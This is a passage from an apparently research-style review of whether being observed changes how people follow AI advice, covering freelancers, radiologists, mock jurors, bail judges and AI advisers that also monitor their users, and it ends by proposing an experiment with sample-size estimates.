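The share of workers who wanted to appear confident in their judgement more than doubled. These workers seem to have been more afraid of looking unsure of themselves than of looking lazy, which might seem the more obvious reason to hide their use of AI. The instructions may have exaggerated the shift, since they reminded the public groups that heavy reliance could worry future employers and suggested using the sentence to address this. But the questionnaire supports the same interpretation, because workers rated confidence as the least important of the three traits to show employers in general and the most important in work with AI.

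The fear was realistic, at least about what other workers thought. When the second job began, 93 returning workers from the public groups each scored 20 profiles of other returning workers. Each profile showed only the person's accuracy and how often they had switched to the AI's answer. Evaluators were more likely to be paired with someone they had scored highly, and they earned 25 cents for each answer that partner got right, so they had a financial reason to predict well.

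On a scale from 0 to 100, an extra percentage point of accuracy raised a worker's score by 1 point, and an extra percentage point of switching lowered it by 0.36, so three additional switches lowered the score slightly more than one wrong answer did. Switching had a statistically significant effect on the scores given by 70 evaluators, and 69 of them gave lower scores for it, even though they had recently done the same work under the same scrutiny.

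This penalty may reflect sound judgment rather than prejudice. If two people finish with the same accuracy, the one who switched less usually had more right answers at the start, so an evaluator could reasonably expect that person to do better next time.

Even so, the workers seem to have overreacted. By the evaluators' weights, switching 4.3 points less often would have raised a worker's score by about 1.5 points (0.36 × 4.3), but the loss of accuracy would have lowered it by 2.7, leaving the worker more than a point worse off. Hiding their reliance would have helped only if evaluators had penalised each switch at least 63 per cent as much as a wrong answer (2.7 ÷ 4.3). Workers may have expected the specialist to penalise switching more than their colleagues did, or they may have overestimated the accuracy of the answers they kept. The calculation uses scores given by fellow workers, and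 the specialist's might have been different.

### Wrong results kept on file

Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, found signs of the opposite reaction. Radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays in four sessions at least a month apart and judged whether each patient needed a follow-up CT scan. Half of the patients had lung cancer. The radiologists had no AI advice in the first session. In the other three, they saw a label with each X-ray, "normal" or "abnormal", that they thought came from an AI. The researchers had written the labels themselves and made 12 of them wrong.

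The radiologists were told in one session that the AI's results would not be saved, and in another that the results would be kept on file. In the last session, the results were also kept, and a box marked any suspicious area.

| Error rate on the X-rays with wrong labels | Cancers missed (AI said "normal") | False alarms (AI said "abnormal") |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2.7% | 51.4% |
| AI result deleted | 26.7% | 80.5% |
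| AI result kept | 33.0% | 86.0% |
| AI result kept, with box | 20.7% | 80.5% |

Radiologists made many more errors in every session when the AI's label was wrong, and keeping the results on file added to those errors. False alarms were 5.5 percentage points more frequent than when the results would be deleted (p = 0.03). Missed cancers were 6.3 points more frequent, but that difference could easily be chance (p = 0.13). Bernstein and colleagues suggest that radiologists were less willing to disagree with the AI on record because agreeing would look safer if a lawyer ever examined the file.

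Only six radiologists took part, all at one institution and all among the paper's authors. The researchers excluded one who had guessed that the study was about the radiologists' own behaviour and had not noticed whether results would be kept or deleted. The other five each read eight X-rays with false "abnormal" labels, making 40 readings per session, so a difference of 5.5 points is about two readings. For missed cancers, the difference is little more than one reading out of 20 per session.

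The radiologists also knew that they were in a study and could not harm a patient or be sued. Bernstein and colleagues think the effect would be larger in a real hospital, which is plausible but untested. An experimenter on a video call wrote down every answer in all four sessions, so the radiologists had no privacy even when the AI's results were deleted. Deletion only prevented anyone from later comparing their decisions with the AI's. The error rates in the table cover only wrong labels, so we can't use them to determine whether a permanent record also made radiologists accept more correct ones.

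### How mock jurors assign blame

Radiologists who worry about the record have some reason to. Michael Bernstein led a later study in which more than 1,300 people considered a radiologist who had missed an abnormality. Participants held the radiologist more culpable if an AI had detected it, according to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025). Bernstein concluded that missing something an AI has correctly found could be legally worse than missing it without AI.

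Penn State's *How AI-integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, an account of a follow-up study, says that mock jurors in the earlier study were less likely to find a radiologist liable if the radiologist had agreed with the AI. Jurors were also more forgiving when they knew how often the AI made mistakes. Hospitals might therefore make it easier for radiologists to overrule an AI by publishing its error rates.

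The follow-up tested whether the way a radiologist works with the AI affects blame. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 participants read about a hypothetical malpractice case. The radiologist had missed a brain bleed on a CT scan, and the patient suffered irreversible brain damage, according to Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI*. Although the mistake and the harm were identical, nearly 75 per cent of participants found that the radiologist had failed in the duty of care after looking at the scan once, compared with 53 per cent when the radiologist had looked at it twice.

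The jurors weren't asked for their reasons. They may have seen a second look as more diligent, or as a sign that the radiologist had formed an independent opinion instead of deferring to the AI. If jurors value independence, as the freelancers' evaluators did, agreeing with an AI protects a doctor only when the agreement doesn't look automatic.

Colleagues may judge doctors by different standards than jurors do. *Barriers to AI Adoption* cites an experiment by Haiyang Yang and others in which physicians rated peers who relied on generative AI as having weaker clinical skills. A radiologist could therefore lose a lawsuit for overruling the AI, even though following it could have hurt their standing in the department.

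All these studies used invented cases. Jurors in a real trial hear expert witnesses and lawyers for both sides and then argue with each other, any of which could change how much the AI's opinion matters.

### Recommendations as cover for judges

A bail judge risks blame when a released defendant commits a crime or doesn't come to court. Albright (2025) argues in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* that an algorithmic recommendation to release can reduce that blame, because the judge can point to the recommendation afterwards.

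The evidence comes from Kentucky, where court officers already used a checklist to classify defendants as low, moderate or high risk. In June 2011 a new law recommended that judges not demand money for the release of low- and moderate-risk defendants. Judges could still demand it by giving a reason as short as "flight risk". The risk score didn't change, and judges could already ask for the risk level, so the new recommendations should have made little difference if judges used them only as information about risk.

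Albright compared about 131,000 cases before and after the law. Release without money became about 50 per cent more common than before for low- and moderate-risk defendants, relative to high-risk defendants, for whom there was no recommendation. Part of that increase may have come from the law's other requirement, that judges consider the risk level. Albright estimated from earlier decisions that judges had already considered the risk level in about 80 per cent of cases before the law. After allowing for the remaining cases, the recommendation alone increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 per cent among defendants near the border between moderate and high risk.

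Albright's model shows how less blame could produce this. Suppose half of the defendants who must pay for release stay in jail because they can't afford it. The judge gives the criticism for detaining someone a weight of 1, and the criticism for a release that goes wrong a weight of 5. The expected criticism is then 0.5 if the judge demands money, and 5 times the chance of misconduct if the judge releases the defendant without it. The judge therefore demands money whenever that chance is above 10 per cent. If the recommendation halves the criticism for a bad release, to 2.5, the threshold rises to 20 per cent. Defendants with a risk between 10 and 20 per cent now go free without paying, although the judge's opinion of them hasn't changed.

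The results fit this model, but they don't measure blame. Judges may have changed their decisions because the legislature had told them what it wanted, or because giving a reason took a little effort. In the abstract on the Minneapolis Fed's website, Albright attributes the results more broadly to recommendations changing "the cost of certain decisions". The more direct support is anecdotal. In New York, judges often said in court that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to. In Milwaukee, after a man released on low bail committed a lethal crime, a district attorney faced calls for removal, partly because the bail was inconsistent with the risk assessment.

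The judges facing re-election in the study by Angelova and colleagues also had reason to fear blame. They became more willing to follow recommendations to detain just before competitive elections, but this effect disappeared soon after the vote, which suggests that the campaign changed their incentives rather than their opinion of the algorithm. The rate of misconduct by defendants before trial changed little. That is surprising, since most judges in these researchers' other study did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. The election effect may have involved too few defendants to alter the overall rate.

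Elections put a judge's whole record under scrutiny, not just their use of an algorithm. A judge who fears an attack ad about a released criminal has a reason to detain more people whether or not the algorithm recommends it. *Barriers to AI Adoption* makes the related point that visibility and career incentives rise together as an election approaches, so the study can't separate their effects as the freelancer experiment did.

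### Being accountable for accuracy

Before modern AI, researchers hoped that observers would make people more careful with automation. In 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested this in a simulated flight task like the one where they had first measured automation bias. Students held accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors of both omission and commission. Accountability for other parts of the job, such as responding quickly, didn't have this benefit.

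Their result helps explain why the freelancers did worse. Workers in all three groups were accountable for accuracy, but those in the public groups were also accountable for their reliance on the AI, which gave them a second, conflicting target. An employer who wants people to use advice well should probably track how many decisions turn out right rather than how often workers agree with the advice.

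*Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid’s Reliability Affect Human Performance* reports a similar benefit in a small experiment. Fifty-two students tried to identify targets in a simulated combat task, using an automated aid that was right 60 or 80 per cent of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more identification errors, but this difference disappeared among those who were accountable for their performance.

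Professionals' behaviour was harder to change. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested trained pilots in airline-style cockpits and found that making them accountable had no significant effect. Years of training and inspections may already have made the pilots feel so accountable that an experimenter could add little. Whatever group they were in, pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) describes the same link between feeling accountable and checking the automation. These are only correlations, and a conscientious pilot might both feel more accountable and check more.

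### A simple rule about blame

The model in *Barriers to AI Adoption* suggests a rule that covers both the freelancers and the radiologists. When a person and an AI disagree, the person follows the AI if

chance that the AI is right − chance that the person is right > blame for following − blame for overriding

Blame here includes embarrassment as well as formal penalties, and we measure it in the same units as accuracy. A 0.10 difference in blame means the person would accept a 10-percentage-point lower chance of being right to avoid the extra blame.

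Suppose the AI has an 85 per cent chance of being right and a freelancer is 80 per cent sure of a different answer. With no difference in blame, the freelancer should switch, which raises the chance of being right by 5 points. If following the AI carries 0.10 more blame than overriding it, the freelancer keeps the worse answer. A radiologist who is 90 per cent sure would normally overrule the same AI. If overriding carries 0.10 more blame than following, the radiologist follows the AI, which lowers the chance of being right by 5 points. A difference in blame in either direction makes some decisions worse and none better, as long as people judge the two chances correctly.

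Whether people follow AI advice more or less when observed may depend on what the observer can see. The freelancers' evaluator would see how often they had switched to the AI's answer, but not on which images. Even correct switches therefore counted against them, while rejecting correct advice looked like any other mistake. A hospital file shows the AI's answer for a particular patient, so if a radiologist wrongly overrules it, anyone who opens the file can see that the AI was right. This explanation is untested, because the experiments also differed in the profession, the task and the stakes. A researcher could test it by giving one group of workers the same task, and telling some that a reviewer would see how often they switched overall and others that the reviewer would see the AI's answer beside each of their mistakes.

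Employers can also change the direction of the effect by rewarding people for using AI. Shopify's chief executive, Tobi Lütke, told staff in April 2025 that the company would add questions about AI use to its performance reviews. Later that year, Meta told employees that what they achieved with AI would count in their reviews from 2026. If such a policy makes overriding advice look worse than following it, the rule predicts that people will accept advice even when their own answer is more likely to be right. Almog's experiments didn't test this, since neither rewarded reliance. Counting how often people use a chatbot also doesn't measure how often they agree with it, since someone who must show frequent use could still check every answer.

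Encouraging people to use AI advice may work better than tracking how often they use it. Almog describes a study by Grimon and Mills of child-protection workers who used an algorithm to help decide which reports to investigate. Their managers encouraged them to consult it in team meetings and trained them to recognise what information they had that the algorithm lacked, and their decisions improved. The managers' open approval may have removed the stigma of using the algorithm, or the training alone may have been enough to improve decisions.

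The rule fails to explain several results. It predicts that reassuring the evaluator would reduce the blame for following the AI, but the reassurance had no effect on the freelancers. It also predicts that workers would give up accuracy only when they gained more in reputation than they lost, but by their colleagues' scoring they lost more than they gained. The rule could still hold if workers misjudged the penalty or their own accuracy, but it would then describe what they believed was in their interest, not what actually was.

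The rule also can't explain why the students made fewer errors when they were accountable for accuracy. It treats the two chances of being right as fixed and predicts only which answer a person will choose. Those students may have looked harder at their instruments, which would improve their own chance of being right and their ability to tell when the automation was wrong. Accountability can change this sensitivity as well as the criterion for accepting advice, but the rule covers only the criterion.

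The greatest weakness of the blame explanation is that it can fit almost any result. If people follow the AI less when watched, we can say they feared blame for following it, and if they follow it more, we can say they feared blame for overriding it. To predict which will happen, researchers would have to measure the blame first. The freelancers' evaluators and the mock jurors provide such measurements, but the evaluators scored profiles only after the work was done, and the jurors judged imaginary radiologists. No one has yet measured how an audience assigns blame and then used those measurements to predict how the people it watches will treat an AI's advice.

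## Does it matter if the AI that advises is also the one watching?

In Almog's experiments, software recorded every switch to the AI's answer, but the workers who changed their behaviour expected a person to read the record. The AI giving the advice could also use the record, for example to grade the worker. People who know this might follow its recommendations more or less often, or become better at telling which ones to follow.

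No published experiment seems to have tested this directly, though one may exist in a specialised field such as clinical software. A direct test would vary only whether the advising AI also monitors its user, and measure how often people accept its right and wrong advice. The nearest studies instead measure how people feel about being monitored, whether they use an AI at all, or how much they let it learn about them.

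The gap matters because an adviser can easily become a monitor. *Barriers to AI Adoption* points out that AI recommendations leave a lasting record that is easy to audit, unlike a colleague's advice in a meeting. Of the 1,039 full-time US workers surveyed in *Labor as Capital* (Cullen, Li and Li, 2025), 65 per cent believed their employer monitored their computer activity, and 86 per cent had tried AI tools at work. Many people therefore already have both an AI adviser and a digital monitor, though not necessarily in the same program.

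### AI teammates and trust ratings

Weng, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *AI is a friend, a teammate, not a supervisor*, studied how people perceive monitoring by AI teammates. The quotation in the title suggests that at least some people accept an AI as a teammate but not as a supervisor. These perceptions, however, don't show whether people will follow the AI's next recommendation. Workers might follow an AI's advice to stay out of trouble even if they dislike being supervised by it, or feel free to ignore the advice because they see the AI as a friend.

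Systems that adapt to a user's estimated trust also observe the person they advise. Srinivasan and Thomason checked whether asking people to rate their trust changed how they used advice on science questions. Those who gave ratings rejected 40.7 per cent of correct advice and accepted 34.8 per cent of wrong advice, compared with 42.0 and 37.2 per cent for those who gave none. Asking for ratings therefore made little difference, but filling in a rating scale is much milder than knowing that an AI is tracking one's disagreements with it.

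### Cars and watches that monitor their users

Many cars that can help with steering also use a camera or sensors in the steering wheel to check whether drivers are paying attention, and remind those who seem distracted. Because the same system both helps and monitors, studies of how drivers respond to these reminders may look like good evidence on advisers that also watch. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research group funded by insurers, has done such studies.

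However, paying attention to the road differs from complying with advice. A reminder is meant to make drivers supervise the car, so a driver who obeys it should be more likely to notice when the steering goes wrong. An AI that flags a doctor for disagreeing with its diagnosis pushes the doctor towards accepting its mistakes. It is also nearly always right to look at the road, while a recommendation can be wrong. And a driver might silence a reminder by touching the wheel without paying any more attention. To learn about reliance, researchers would have to measure whether drivers correct the car's steering errors more often when the car monitors them.

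How a car explains its monitoring can affect trust. Sandhaus, Choksi and Ju (2024), in *Regaining Trust*, showed 42 people online prototypes of an in-car camera system that monitors health. A more transparent design affected how creepy people found the system and how much they trusted it with their data. The study examined whether people would accept the camera, not whether they would follow its warnings.

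*WatchGuardian* (2025) describes a closer example of an AI that watches people and tells them what to do. Its smartwatch system detects actions that wearers want to avoid, such as touching their face, and prompts them to stop. One participant stopped the unwanted action for a while after the watch had detected it several times. Some participants competed with the AI for control over their own behaviour, and others treated it as a playful companion. Three thought its vibrations felt stronger than those of a version that followed fixed rules.

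A person who obeys the watch and one who wants to beat it may both stop touching their face, so we can't tell their attitudes from their behaviour alone. The evidence for these attitudes comes from interview remarks, and the participants had chosen which actions to avoid. Workers may react less playfully when their employer has chosen the goal.

### Uncertainty about where the data will go

An AI that monitors people collects data about them, and they may not know who will end up with it. In *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff*, Erlei, Abbas and colleagues (2026) tested how this affects people's willingness to use an AI. In a simulated online shop, 610 people chose between a standard basket of products worth 20 coins to them and an AI-personalised basket worth 35, with 50 coins worth a dollar.

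Participants who chose the AI gave it either demographic data (gender, age and income range) or data about preferences, such as attitudes to risk. For some participants, the data might leak to a seller's pricing algorithm, which would then raise a later price by 30 coins. Others gave the AI their demographic data, but a lottery decided whether they faced the higher price. This let the researchers separate dislike of a leak from dislike of losing money.

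Half of the groups knew that the chance of the price increase was 30 per cent. The others knew only that it was between 10 and 50 per cent.

| Share who chose the AI | Chance known | Chance uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery | About 50% | 56% |
| Possible leak of preference data | About 50% | 42% |
| Possible leak of demographic data | About 50% | 34% |

A possible leak deterred people no more than a lottery with the same cost when they knew the chance of a leak, but it deterred many more people when the chance was uncertain. Yet the AI was a good deal financially. At a 30 per cent chance of a leak, the expected cost was 9 coins, which left the personalised basket worth 26, compared with 20 for the standard one. Even at a 50 per cent chance, the two baskets were worth the same.

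Participants reported feeling more betrayed by a leak than by losing the lottery. Erlei and colleagues suggest that uncertainty let people assume the worst about the chance of a leak, which made the AI look less profitable and let their dislike of betrayal determine their choice.

The evidence for a difference between known and uncertain chances is weaker than it looks in the table. With about 100 people in each group, we estimate that the difference between two of these effects has a standard error of about 10 percentage points. The 22-point drop for demographic data is large enough to distinguish from the absence of a drop when the chance was known, but the 14-point drop for preference data is not.

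If the finding carries over to the workplace, a vague warning that an assistant "may share activity data" could drive staff away from it, while a precise statement of the risk might not. But participants decided only whether to use the AI, and its basket was always worth more before any price increase. The experiment therefore can't show whether privacy fears make people better or worse at rejecting bad advice.

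### An assistant with access to private information

In *Autonomy Matters*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when an AI also acts on personal information. After 450 people supplied real personal data, an AI agent spoke for each of them in a simulated group chat, either a work meeting or a discussion of a family trip. For some participants, the agent used the data without considering what they wanted to keep private. These people were more worried about privacy, trusted the agent less and were less willing to use it.

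The damage was smaller when the agent asked permission only before sending anything sensitive than when people had to approve every message. Zhang and colleagues think the selective requests gave people a greater sense of control. An employer might similarly reduce mistrust of an AI that both advises and monitors by having it ask permission before passing on sensitive records, though it's unclear whether that would improve how people use its advice.

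People were more willing to use an agent that used personal data but respected their privacy preferences than one with no personal data, though they trusted the two about equally. All of these outcomes were ratings. Since some participants had to approve each message, a similar experiment could measure overreliance on an AI that knows a lot about its user by planting unsuitable messages and counting how many of them participants approve.

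### Workers who learn that their data trains AI

Cullen and colleagues, whose study is still a preliminary draft, showed each of 1,039 workers one of two short videos about AI in the workplace. Both videos told workers that AI might be able to do some of their tasks, but only one explained that companies can train such systems on recordings of employees at work.

Workers who saw that explanation became less willing to share their expertise. They scored 35 per cent higher than workers who saw the other video on an index of refusals, which included refusing to document their work, record a demonstration or accept more monitoring. More of them also said they would slow down or avoid monitored systems if their employer watched them, but this 19 per cent increase could be due to chance.

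When workers decided about their own data, the effect was much smaller. The researchers asked participants, many of whom took surveys for extra income, for permission to use their answers to develop an AI that takes surveys. Willingness fell by only about 3 per cent, a marginally significant result. Workers who knew how companies use such data also asked for $13 more to complete a long survey for training the AI, but this difference was not statistically significant. When answering a questionnaire, people may object more strongly to giving an AI their knowledge than they do in practice.

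Withholding knowledge could still affect reliance in a way a simple advice experiment would miss. If workers hide what they know from an assistant that learns from them, its advice will be worse, and it may then be sensible to follow it less often. Workers might also stop consulting it so that it has less to record. *Barriers to AI Adoption* cites a comparable case, Houeix's finding that taxi businesses in Senegal adopted digital payments more slowly because the payments made data observable.

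### Four possible reactions

These studies make it plausible that people would react to an AI adviser that also monitors them, but they don't show how. People might defer to it. If the AI grades their work, agreeing with it may be the easiest way to get a good grade, even when they think it is wrong.

Suppose a worker disagrees with the AI on a yes-or-no question and is 70 per cent sure of being right. The worker's grade gives weight w to agreeing with the AI and 1 − w to being correct. Keeping the original answer earns 0.7 × (1 − w) on average, and switching to the AI's answer earns w + 0.3 × (1 − w), so switching is better whenever w is above about 0.29. A grade that depends only 30 per cent on agreement would therefore reward the worker for following advice that is probably wrong. In jobs where the correct answer is learned late or never, the AI's answer may be the only standard available,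 which makes w equal to 1.

Resentment would have the opposite effect. The students in Schlund and Zitek's experiment complained more about surveillance by a supposed AI than by a person. Someone who resents an AI's monitoring could reject its good recommendations along with its bad ones.

Monitoring, like AI review, might make people check more carefully or make them relax. Relaxing makes little sense when the same AI advises and monitors, because an AI that gave a wrong answer will probably miss the mistake when it reviews the decision. A separate AI would be more likely to catch the mistake, as long as it didn't make the same errors.

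If researchers recorded people's answers before and after the advice, they could tell these reactions apart.

| Reaction | Answers before advice | Sensitivity to whether advice is right | Criterion for accepting advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deference | No change | No change | More lenient |
| Resentment | No change | No change | Stricter |
| Careful checking | More accurate | Higher | No clear prediction |
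| Relaxed effort | Less accurate | Lower | No clear prediction |

If being watched by the AI leads some people to accept more of its advice and others to accept less, the average acceptance rate might not change. Researchers should therefore also check whether acceptance rates vary more from person to person.

### An experiment to separate them

A suitable experiment would randomly assign people to four groups. The AI that gives the advice would monitor how the first group uses it, a separate AI would monitor the second, a person would monitor the third, and nobody would monitor the fourth. Everyone would get the same advice, some of it right and some wrong.

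Comparing the group monitored by its AI adviser with the group monitored by a separate AI shows whether it matters that the adviser is also the observer. Comparing the separate-AI group with the group monitored by a person shows whether it matters that the observer is a machine, and the unmonitored group shows the effect of being observed at all. Researchers still need data from the unmonitored group, so they could honestly promise to store it without names and look only at group averages.

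Participants might judge 100 yes-or-no cases, answering once before and once after seeing the AI's answer. If they and the AI are each right 70 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, the AI will correctly contradict each person's first answer about 21 times and wrongly contradict it about 21 times. That is enough right and wrong advice to study sensitivity across a group, and the researchers can tell participants truthfully how accurate the AI is.

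All observers should receive the same information, namely how many final answers were right and how often the participant switched. In every group, pay should depend only on accuracy. Otherwise, someone who follows the AI to earn a better grade would look like someone who feels pressure to agree with it.

Each observer should also send the same written feedback, as in the second of Schlund and Zitek's brainstorming experiments. But people may suspect that a written message from a person is automated, which is partly why Almog used video calls. Researchers could ask participants afterwards who they believed had monitored them.

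### How many people it would take

The number of participants depends on the size of the effect and on how much people differ from one another. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference between two groups at the usual 5 per cent significance level,

people per group ≈ 15.7 × (standard deviation ÷ difference between groups)²

Almog's two experiments on visible reliance provide starting values. We calculated the standard deviations from the precision of the published estimates.

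| Result to detect | Standard deviation (points) | Difference (points) | People per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online study, switching in all rounds | 15.6 | 4.5 | 190 |
| Online study, switching when the AI disagreed | 19.3 | 6.9 | 120 |
| Freelancers, switching in all rounds | 13.8 | 4.3 | 160 |

These sample sizes would be too small for the proposed experiment. They are for comparing people whose reliance another person would see with people whose reliance would stay private, and the difference between two AI observers is probably smaller. If it were half the 6.9 points Almog found when the AI disagreed, the experiment would need about 490 people per group, or roughly 2,000 in all.

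A sample of that size could also detect moderate changes in judgement. One simple measure of judgement is the share of right advice a person accepts minus the share of wrong advice they accept. If each share had a standard deviation of about 20 points across people, this gap would have a standard deviation of 20 points if the two shares had a correlation of 0.5, and 28 if they were uncorrelated. With 500 people per group, researchers could reliably detect a change in the gap as small as 3.5 to 5 points, depending on the correlation.

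Participants in Almog's online study earned $11.20 on average, so paying 2,000 people at that rate would cost about $22,400, plus the recruitment platform's fees. The researchers could roughly halve the sample by first measuring how each person uses advice without monitoring, if those early acceptance rates correlated at about 0.7 with later ones. But people who notice that monitoring begins halfway through may guess what the experiment is about and behave accordingly.

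A single session would also miss reactions that take months to develop, such as growing used to the monitoring or learning what the AI flags. And because every participant would see the advice, the experiment couldn't identify people who would rather not consult an AI that monitors them. Another version could let people choose, case by case, whether to see the AI's answer.
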